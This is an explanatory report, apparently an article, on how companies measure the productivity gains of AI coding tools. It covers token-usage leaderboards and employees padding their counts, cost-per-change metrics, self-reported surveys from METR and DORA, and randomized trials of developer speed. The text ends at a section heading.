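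After spending its 2026 AI budget in four months, Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The overspending is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become (Willison, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison also notes that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber's US software engineers.

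Meta and Amazon confirmed that their leaderboards existed, and Uber confirmed that it had imposed a cap. The only source for Salesforce's minimum is one unnamed engineer. Most accounts of staff padding their usage counts also come from unnamed employees, at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon. Amazon's senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly acknowledged the padding and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* attributes that quotation to unnamed people who heard the remarks.

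### How employees raised their counts

The accounts from different companies fit together into a fairly consistent method:

1. Find a safe number. Many Salesforce developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.
2. Give the AI work it doesn't need to do. A Microsoft engineer asked it questions that the documentation already answered, and got the answers ten times more slowly.
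3. Make each task consume more. Ankit Jain, who founded a community for engineering leaders, told LeadDev that people split work into extra turns and choose expensive reasoning settings for trivial tasks.
4. Leave agents running. Some Meta employees did this for hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.
5. Discard the results. The Microsoft engineer had the AI prototype features with no intention of building them, and Salesforce developers requested whole products unrelated to their jobs.

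A token count can't distinguish any of this from useful work, because useful work can produce the same count. A developer may discard a prototype after learning from it that the idea was bad, which could save months. An agent may need all night to trace a difficult bug. These cases differ from padding in why the person started the task and what became of the output, and the count includes neither. Meta engineers could recognize the waste because they could read their colleagues' prompts, but the leaderboard showed only totals.

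Fear seems to have mattered as much as competition. The Microsoft engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to reach the leaderboard. One Amazon employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained about too little AI use. Closing a leaderboard may therefore change little if managers can still see the usage counts.

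Padding can also make AI use less safe, because an agent can make real mistakes even when its task is pointless. Amazon staff inflated their counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can start code deployments and act in other workplace software. Several employees told the Financial Times that they worried about giving it such permissions. A Meta developer told Gergely that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-generated code whose author seemed to care more about volume than quality. This is one person's impression, without a count of outages to support it.

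### Targets for AI-assisted code

Meta created a similar incentive by setting targets for AI-assisted code. In the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in its creation organization, which is responsible for its core platforms, to write more than 75% of their code with AI. People Matters attributes this to internal documents seen by Business Insider.

An engineer whose AI share is 70% could reach the target by finding more work that suits an agent, or by giving the agent small edits that would be faster to type by hand. Both raise the share equally, however Meta counts it. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) reports that some Meta staff told agents to make meaningless code changes to increase their usage figures. If those changes reached the codebase, they would have raised the AI share too.

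The pressure probably varied between teams. *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* reports that Meta's Scalable Machine Learning organization had a goal of 50% to 80% AI-assisted code for February, but a senior engineering manager there noted, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Engineers have little reason to fake their share of AI-assisted code if nobody tracks it.

### The case for counting tokens

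Companies had a reason to reward AI use at first. The analyst Gil Luria argues in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, but also warns that people will use more of whatever they are rewarded for using. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. That is an executive's estimate for one exceptional engineer, and others might gain far less from the same spending.

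Low token counts are easier to interpret than high ones. A team that uses almost no tokens is hardly using the tool, so a manager can ask why and offer help. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) reports that Angie Jones, a former vice-president of engineering at the payments company Block, tracked tokens for this purpose and stopped once adoption was clear. Jain thinks other companies went wrong when they used an onboarding metric to manage performance.

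Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has kept counting tokens. It built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. If a person's spending spikes within a day, Shopify can cut off access at once, and the person can renew it if the spike was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, also asks the heaviest users what they are working on, since the counts don't show this. Thawar told Gergely that looking at who spends the most per token is more revealing than looking at who spends the most overall, because developers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. Thawar spoke on the record but helps run the system being assessed.

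Wasteful use may also have been less common than the headlines suggested. The research firm SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 corporate customers, and *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) concludes that the reports about Meta and Uber were overstated and reflected poor incentives not found elsewhere. Most of the companies capped spending, at anywhere from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars per employee a month, and at many of them most employees spent far less than the cap.

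SemiAnalysis sells a model of token spending to investors, and it found some of its interviewees at an AI industry conference, where people may be reluctant to describe waste at their own firms. But spending data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, support its findings. Ramp's median customer spent $136 per employee a year, compared with almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile. Few companies spent enough for padded usage to cost them much, so the worst waste was probably concentrated among heavy spenders that gave staff a reason to care about their token counts.

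Caps on token spend, by contrast, can lower recorded use without lowering actual use. Huang and colleagues found employees drafting ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which their companies did not meter, before spending metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Cost per surviving change

Spending becomes more informative when an organization compares it with results. Gergely reports in another issue of *The Pulse* that one software company of about 2,000 people does this every month and adjusts its AI use if spending rises but outcomes don't improve. Amazon replaced Kirorank's token counts with a measure called "normalised deployments". *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (Seven, 2026) describes it as an attempt to measure whether AI-generated code is useful and ships, but heise describes it as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, which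 would still reward AI use.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a broader measure, the cost to serve software. AWS's *Measuring the Impact of AI Assistants on Software Development* defines it as the total cost of development, infrastructure and operations divided by the number of units delivered. A unit is a deployment or a completed pull request, depending on how the team builds its software. But a deployment that fails the next day still counts as delivered.

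A stricter version counts only changes that last:

cost per surviving change = (AI spending + staff cost) ÷ merged changes that last 30 days without a fix or rollback.

Staff cost has to include time spent on review and repairs. Otherwise, the measure would favour code that is quick to produce and slow to check. Suppose a team adopts coding agents and compares two months, waiting 30 days after each to see which changes survive:

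| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| AI spending | $0 | $12,000 |
| Merged changes | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that survive 30 days | 90 | 110 |
| Cost per merged change | $600 | $480 |
| Cost per surviving change | $667 | $655 |

The agents cut the cost per merged change by 20%, but the cost per surviving change by less than 2%. The cost per surviving change fell even though the number of the team's changes that needed a fix or rollback rose from 10 to 40. An organization that cares about safety should therefore report the number of failed changes next to the cost.

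A team can game this measure too. If it splits every change in two and both halves of each good change survive, the cost falls from $655 to $327 with no extra work. Developers can postpone a fix until day 31, or hide it inside a new feature. They can add code that nobody uses, which rarely needs fixing. Most dangerously, they can spend less time on review, which reduces staff cost immediately but lets through errors that may not surface for months.

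Someone outside the team can make cost per surviving change harder to game by checking a random sample of changes for size, usefulness and disguised fixes, and rechecking some after 90 days. AWS always pairs its cost figure with "tension metrics", which track whether savings have harmed things like security or resilience. Cost per surviving change needs the same kind of safeguard, because a change that deletes customers' data counts as one failed change, just like one that misspells a button's label.

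## Surveys and self-reported gains

Usage logs and bills can't show what people would have achieved without AI, so many organizations ask their staff, whose answers are usually favourable. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), more than 80% of survey respondents thought AI had increased their productivity. But Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites a February 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives, in which over 80% of firms reported that AI had had no impact on productivity in three years. Both groups could be right, because a developer can save time that the firm never turns into extra output.

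Self-reported gains can also change in ways that are hard to believe. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in Atlassian's annual survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. AI tools improved a great deal over that year, so they probably didn't start saving people less time. Atlassian may have surveyed different developers, or developers may have grown so used to AI that they no longer remember how long the work took without it.

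### METR's survey of speed and value

To get more careful answers, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more the work was worth to the respondents, their teams or their leadership because of AI (value).

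The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Speed can rise more than value because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the other 36 hours go to work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same output would have taken

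36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours,

so the person seems to be 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they would never have spent 120 hours on the website. They would have skipped it, and lost only the little it was worth.

METR suspects that when Anthropic's staff estimate their gains from AI in surveys, they think of all the tasks they did with it, including those they would otherwise have skipped. If so, the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff estimated in March is probably too high.

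Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to judge. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in the same month without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers didn't match well. METR also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

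Respondents also estimated how the gain in value had changed. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain developers reported during METR's randomized trial early that year, when they overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. The later figures could be more accurate, since the tools have improved, but the survey alone can't establish that.

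#### METR's reasons for doubt

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, which would suggest that everyone else's answers were too high. But the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI.

METR then examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. These were the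 most extreme answers, so they don't show how much a typical respondent exaggerated.

The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with unusual views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey, even though METR paid about 70% of participants.

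METR checked the answers for contradictions and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents. The remaining answers were fairly consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of the work. Respondents also didn't have to pay the amount they named. METR suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

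### Why people misjudge their gains

The basic difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened without AI. A developer may know that a job took three hours with an agent, but has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. That guess probably gets worse as they write less code themselves.

Developers can also mistake lower effort for higher speed. Reading an agent's code may be less tiring than writing it, so an hour of reading may seem shorter. The reduced effort benefits the developer, but it doesn't mean the software was ready sooner.

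People may also leave out the time they spend waiting. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 25 waiting, 20 checking the result and 15 correcting it, for a total of 65 minutes. A developer who forgets the wait will remember 40 minutes and report saving a third of the time, when the job took five minutes longer. The agent did free up some of the developer's time if they finished another task during the wait, but not if they read the news.

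Respondents may also tell their employer what it hopes to hear. At a company that ranks people by token use, an employee who reports no benefit could look unskilled or uncooperative. But DORA heard in interviews that managers in some organizations began to expect more work when they believed AI had freed up capacity. Developers there have a reason to understate the time they save, as do people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Anonymous surveys reduce both problems, but they don't help people estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

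METR recommends asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, instead of relying mainly on individual workers. Managers and researchers can compare several people's output, but a manager who chose the tool may want it to succeed.

### Perceived and objective results

If self-reports were too favourable, studies that rely on them should find more benefits than studies that measure the work. Wittig and colleagues found this pattern in the 45 papers they reviewed. Their 187 markers of productivity range from the time a task took to how satisfied developers felt, and they classified each result as positive, negative, neutral or mixed:

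| Type of marker | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 64 (71%) | 6 (7%) | 15 (17%) | 5 (6%) | 90 |
| Objective | 42 (55%) | 11 (14%) | 23 (30%) | 1 (1%) | 77 |

Objective results were about twice as likely as perceived ones to be negative. Results were also more often positive when researchers only described a tendency (81%) than when they ran a statistical test (54%).

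These percentages are less reliable than they look, because they come from only the 27 of 45 papers that explicitly studied productivity, and some papers supplied several results. A survey with ten similar questions could add ten positive results to the table, even though it is one piece of evidence. Wittig and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between perceived and objective markers, but they call the test exploratory because it treats results from the same paper as independent. The table also doesn't account for effect size or the number of participants, which ranged from 5 to 88,022.

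The 16-percentage-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. Part of it may come from the wording of questionnaires. Developers who disagree with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down. Researchers who treat disagreement as neutral will miss some of the slowdowns.

Many of the objective markers counted activity, such as commits or lines of code, rather than outcomes, so the 55% could also be too favourable.

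Developers were much more critical when researchers asked about the tool itself. Five of the eight results on how developers assessed AI tools were negative, mostly because of wrong code or invented information. Someone can believe that AI makes them faster and also that it often makes mistakes, so a high productivity rating is weak evidence of safety.

### DORA's findings on AI

DORA runs one of the largest surveys of software work. In June and July 2025, it surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in more than 100 countries, and 90% of them used AI at work. DORA gave each respondent an AI adoption score based on how much they said they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem.

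DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) compares respondents with similar traits, working environments and processes. Those with higher AI adoption scores reported higher throughput, better code and more time spent on valuable work, but also more instability, such as failed changes. Adoption was most strongly associated with how effective people felt, followed by instability.

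The associations were modest. DORA expressed them in standard deviations, which measure how widely respondents' answers vary. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations, for example, would move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement" but definitely an improvement.

A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA suggests, plausibly, that tools improved and teams learned to use them. But TechTarget reports that DORA also measured the outcomes differently in 2025, which could explain part of the reversal.

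#### Why the associations don't show cause

A start-up under pressure to ship might use a lot of AI, release often and have frequent failures. It would fit DORA's pattern even if AI caused neither the speed nor the failures. DORA adjusts for differences between respondents, but only for those it measured.

A team's performance could also be a cause of its AI adoption rather than a result. A team with excellent tests may trust AI more because the tests catch the AI's mistakes. Trust is part of the adoption score, so good engineering could raise that score. A team with frequent failures might turn to AI for help with repairs. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, so it can't determine which came first.

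The same person also supplied both sets of answers. Respondents estimated their change failure rate by choosing a range, from 0–2% up to more than 64%, and DORA didn't check these estimates against deployment records. An optimistic respondent might overrate both AI and their team. But optimism should make failures look rarer, so it can't easily explain why heavier AI users reported more instability. That makes the instability finding somewhat more convincing than the favourable ones, though the example of the hurried start-up still applies.

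DORA acknowledges most of this. In a footnote, it says it describes its 2025 results as comparisons rather than effects to avoid giving false assurance about causes. Yet in the executive summary, it states that AI adoption "now improves software delivery throughput". The footnote describes the evidence more accurately than this causal claim does.

DORA found no sign that instability did less damage when AI adoption was high. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less with AI because teams can repair failures faster.

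#### DORA's 2026 report

The 2026 report on return on investment uses the 2025 survey results to examine whether AI pays for itself. DORA now describes the extra instability as part of a J-curve, a temporary dip before larger gains. It attributes the dip to the time people need to learn the tools, the work of adapting testing and approval to more code, and the time developers spend checking AI output, which it calls a "verification tax".

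A temporary dip is possible, but DORA's data don't show a recovery. To detect one, DORA would have to follow the same teams over several years. Two successive DORA surveys found more instability among heavier AI users, and the median AI user in the second already had 16 months of experience. The data are also getting old, and they mostly describe coding assistants, since 61% of respondents in mid-2025 never used AI as an agent working largely without supervision.

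DORA also offers a calculator for estimating the return on AI, but warns that its results are highly uncertain. Its worked examples show how much the result can depend on the estimate of time saved. In one, the time saved is worth $11 million, and in another, extra features bring in almost $1 million. In a third, deployments rise from 50 to 56 a year and the failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. If a company with these figures had overestimated its time savings by a factor of two, the $5.5 million error would far exceed both the revenue from new features and the added cost of downtime.

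### What surveys measure well

Surveys are much more reliable when people don't have to imagine working without AI. For example, only the respondents know how much they trust a tool. In DORA's 2025 survey, 24% trusted the quality of AI output a lot or a great deal, 46% trusted it somewhat, and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. A team whose trust rises sharply after a new model arrives may start checking its output less, which would give managers a reason to look at the team's reviews.

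Strain is another example. DORA found no association between AI adoption and either burnout or friction, meaning obstacles to getting work done. It suggests that friction may move to other parts of the work, as developers spend less effort typing and more on deciding what to ask for and checking the result. Researchers seldom use surveys to measure strain. Wittig and colleagues found only three papers that measured developers' well-being, through stress, fatigue or discomfort, and none of them was among the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity.

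Surveys can also show how people spend their time, including on work that no tool records. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. A company that counted only its developers' time savings would miss the time its leaders spend on this work.

People find it hard to describe how they divide their time in general. The most common fault METR found in its data was that people's activities added up to far more than 100% of their working time. DORA instead asked AI users how long they had interacted with AI on their most recent workday, and the median answer was two hours. A specific day is easier to remember, and an organization can compare the answers with its usage logs for that day.

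## Randomized trials of speed

Randomized trials don't rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, but in software development the results vary widely. One trial found that AI cut working time by more than half, and another found that AI increased it by about a fifth. The trials tested different tools on different people, and they didn't all measure the same outcome.

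### The first trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial from May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. Three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The team hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The researchers timed each person from receiving the files until the code passed 12 automated tests.

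Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 21% to 89%. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished.

The task suited the tool because it was short and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The researchers also paid more for faster work, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. They did not assess the quality of the code beyond the tests. Yet 55% became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews.

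Participants underestimated the benefit. On average, they guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, which would have cut a 161-minute job to about two hours rather than the measured 71 minutes. The control group gave the same average after watching a one-minute demonstration, so experience with the tool may have had little effect on the guesses.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead of a set task. They combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the others. The researchers measured completed tasks, mainly by counting pull requests, and found a 26% increase. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

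Results varied between the companies. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives increases of 12.9–21.8% in weekly pull requests at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. The combined figure is higher than either range, so it must reflect a larger effect at the third company, a different calculation, or both. Many developers also did not follow their assignment, for example by ignoring the tool after getting access.

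Pull requests are only a proxy for useful work, but the experiments were much larger than the freelance trial and covered work the companies wanted done. The experiments are better evidence of what completion tools did for ordinary developers in 2022–2024, and they suggest a gain well below 55.8%.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is METR's study of how AI affects experts working on code they know well. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

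The trial randomized tasks, not people, so each developer worked both with and without AI:

1. The developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, splitting up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, then submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
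5. The developer reported the total time, including the time spent after review.

Developers defined the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so AI couldn't inflate the result by leading them to split one change into several. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased the time per task by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. A simple comparison of averages would have given an increase of 34%.

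Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while developers believed it had taken about 80. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the lower end of the interval, they would still have overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points.

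The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about how AI would change those times. The freelancers in 2022 had erred in the other direction, so a firm can't correct its own survey results by subtracting a standard amount.

#### Why AI may have slowed them down

Developers in the trial were allowed but not required to use AI, so they could have stopped whenever it wasted their time. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers kept using it because they wrongly believed it was helping. This is one of five causes they found likely, out of the 21 they examined.

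Two other factors were the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had done before, but it could help a great deal on unfamiliar ones. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

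The AI was also unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line kept an old feature working. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and started again by hand. In the recordings that METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They spent only about 4% waiting for the AI, which is too little to explain the slowdown by itself.

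Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, gives a plausible reason the work felt faster. Denicola found that trying to make the agent do everything was like a game, and more fun than writing many similar tests by hand. But Denicola also noted a lot of wasted time. The agent ignored the style of the existing code and got stuck on simple jobs like sorting filenames. On the tasks without AI, Denicola simply wrote code for a project they knew well.

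#### Objections to the result

Some critics thought the developers were too new to the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. But AI slowed those with Cursor experience by about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Denicola, who had little experience with agents, also doubted that inexperience mattered much, because the agent mode wasn't hard to learn. These comparisons involve very few people, so they can't rule out a benefit from much longer practice.

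Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work on each task. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI. But developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

A more serious limitation is the unusual setting. Few employees have worked on the same code for five years, and Becker and colleagues note that their result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools have also changed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively instead of letting it run on its own. Denicola worked on one task at a time, and later thought it would have been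 better to give all nine tasks that allowed AI to separate agents and review their work as it arrived.

How far the result applies elsewhere depends on how much AI's effect varies between settings, which a single trial can't measure. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the data on the assumption that the effect varies as much as effects do across medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The probability that AI slows developers down on average was between 66% and 79%. The range of times is wide largely because of the borrowed assumption, but it is still a reason for firms not to expect the same 19% slowdown. The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these 16 developers in early 2025 without their noticing, but weak evidence about a firm using agents today.

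### METR's follow-up and its biases

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools that included the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial's 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

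With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objected to posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers only ten people, and METR considers the whole dataset an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

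#### Missing developers and tasks

The main problem was that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

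A simple example shows how this can hide a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The average saving is

(6 × 10% + 4 × 50%) ÷ 10 = 26%.

If the developer keeps the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured time saving will be only 10%, however carefully the researchers randomize the rest.

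METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made developers less willing to risk doing a tedious task by hand, adding to the selection of both people and tasks. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because both the pay and the tools had changed.

#### Unfinished tasks and unreliable times

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the average time without AI will be too short and AI will look less useful than it is. METR considered this less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

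Developers' time became hard to record. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for the 40 minutes that the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The job took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Logging the hour would hide the benefit of doing two jobs at once, while logging 20 minutes would leave out any time lost in switching between them. Developers who run several agents at once face this problem all day, and their logged times could be too high or too low.

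The finished work wasn't always comparable either. Some developers said that the quality of their work, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. Finishing faster is not a clear gain if the developer also left out the tests.

#### Why the true speedup is probably larger

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup, because the trial tended to lose the developers and tasks that AI was expected to help most. Unfinished control tasks would probably also make the estimate understate the speedup. But METR notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimate could be.

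The argument relies partly on developers' expectations, which were wrong in the first trial, so a developer who refuses to do a task by hand may be overestimating how much AI would help. But the argument only requires that AI help more, on average, with the tasks developers held back than with those they submitted. That seems likely when the examples include a choice between 2 hours and 20. METR's conversations with participants also suggested that AI was speeding them up more than in early 2025. It is therefore reasonable to think that the true speedup was larger than the estimate, but the trial can't show how much larger.

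### Trials of newer tools

Evidence on coding agents has been slow to arrive. In May, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) noted that the economic studies of AI productivity it reviewed had all tested code-completion or chat tools. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), published in July, reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm developers' understanding.

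METR changed its approach and ran a pilot with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

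This design avoids the worst problems of the previous trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away, and participants can't hold back tasks. METR can also measure the script's running time directly instead of asking people how well they did. But the 1.8 is one model's advantage over another, not how much either helps compared with no AI, and it comes from a single task with an unusually clear measure of success. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that studies in which researchers assign the tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs.

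Researchers could repeat a fixed-task trial whenever a new model comes out. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes about 50 tasks that take a person with AI an average of an hour each, at a cost of around $10,000 per model. Under this proposal, researchers would estimate the time without AI rather than measure it. An error in that estimate would affect every reported speedup, but would affect comparisons between models less.

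METR has also looked for methods that don't need a control group. In one research note, it used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. It also assessed Anthropic's research pace without a control group. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate of about twice the previous pace falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

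### How a firm can run its own trial

A firm has an advantage over outside researchers because it controls who gets a tool and when. It can also run a trial without asking anyone to give up AI entirely. Shore suggests that many firms will be comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI. That comparison is often more useful, since few firms are still deciding whether to use AI at all.

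Shore's method adapts METR's first trial. People estimate how long each task will take before they know whether they will use AI, and the firm then decides that at random. It compares the ratio of actual to estimated time for the same person or team with and without AI, so habitual optimists don't distort the result. Any other improvements the firm has made, such as faster answers from business experts, should apply to both kinds of task, or the firm would wrongly credit AI for them. The firm should also mix the two kinds of task over the same period instead of comparing this year with last year.

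Randomizing by task works best when tasks are small and separate. If agents run in parallel, or developers leave out of the trial the tasks they most like using AI for, a firm would do better to randomize whole teams.

#### Randomize teams or start dates

A staggered start makes a randomized trial easier to accept, because everyone gets the tool in the end. A firm with 24 teams could draw lots to give 12 of them a new agent in January and the other 12 in July. The later teams are the control group until July. The firm shouldn't let the most eager teams go first, since they may already be the fastest. The gap between the two dates also has to be long enough for faults in the early teams' work to surface.

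The drawback is a smaller sample, with 24 teams instead of several hundred tasks. If output per team typically varies by about 30% of the average (one standard deviation), a comparison of 12 teams with 12 others will have an interval of roughly 25 percentage points on each side of the estimate. A real gain of 10% would be too small to detect. Adjusting for each team's pre-trial output can narrow the interval to roughly 15 points on each side if past output predicts current output well (a correlation of 0.8). The firm has to calculate these intervals from the number of teams, not the number of developers, because members of a team share a codebase, a manager and often the same problems.

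Small firms may therefore be unable to measure modest gains this way. They could still detect a very large gain, or rule one out, which might be enough to decide whether an expensive licence is worth buying.

#### Analyse by assignment

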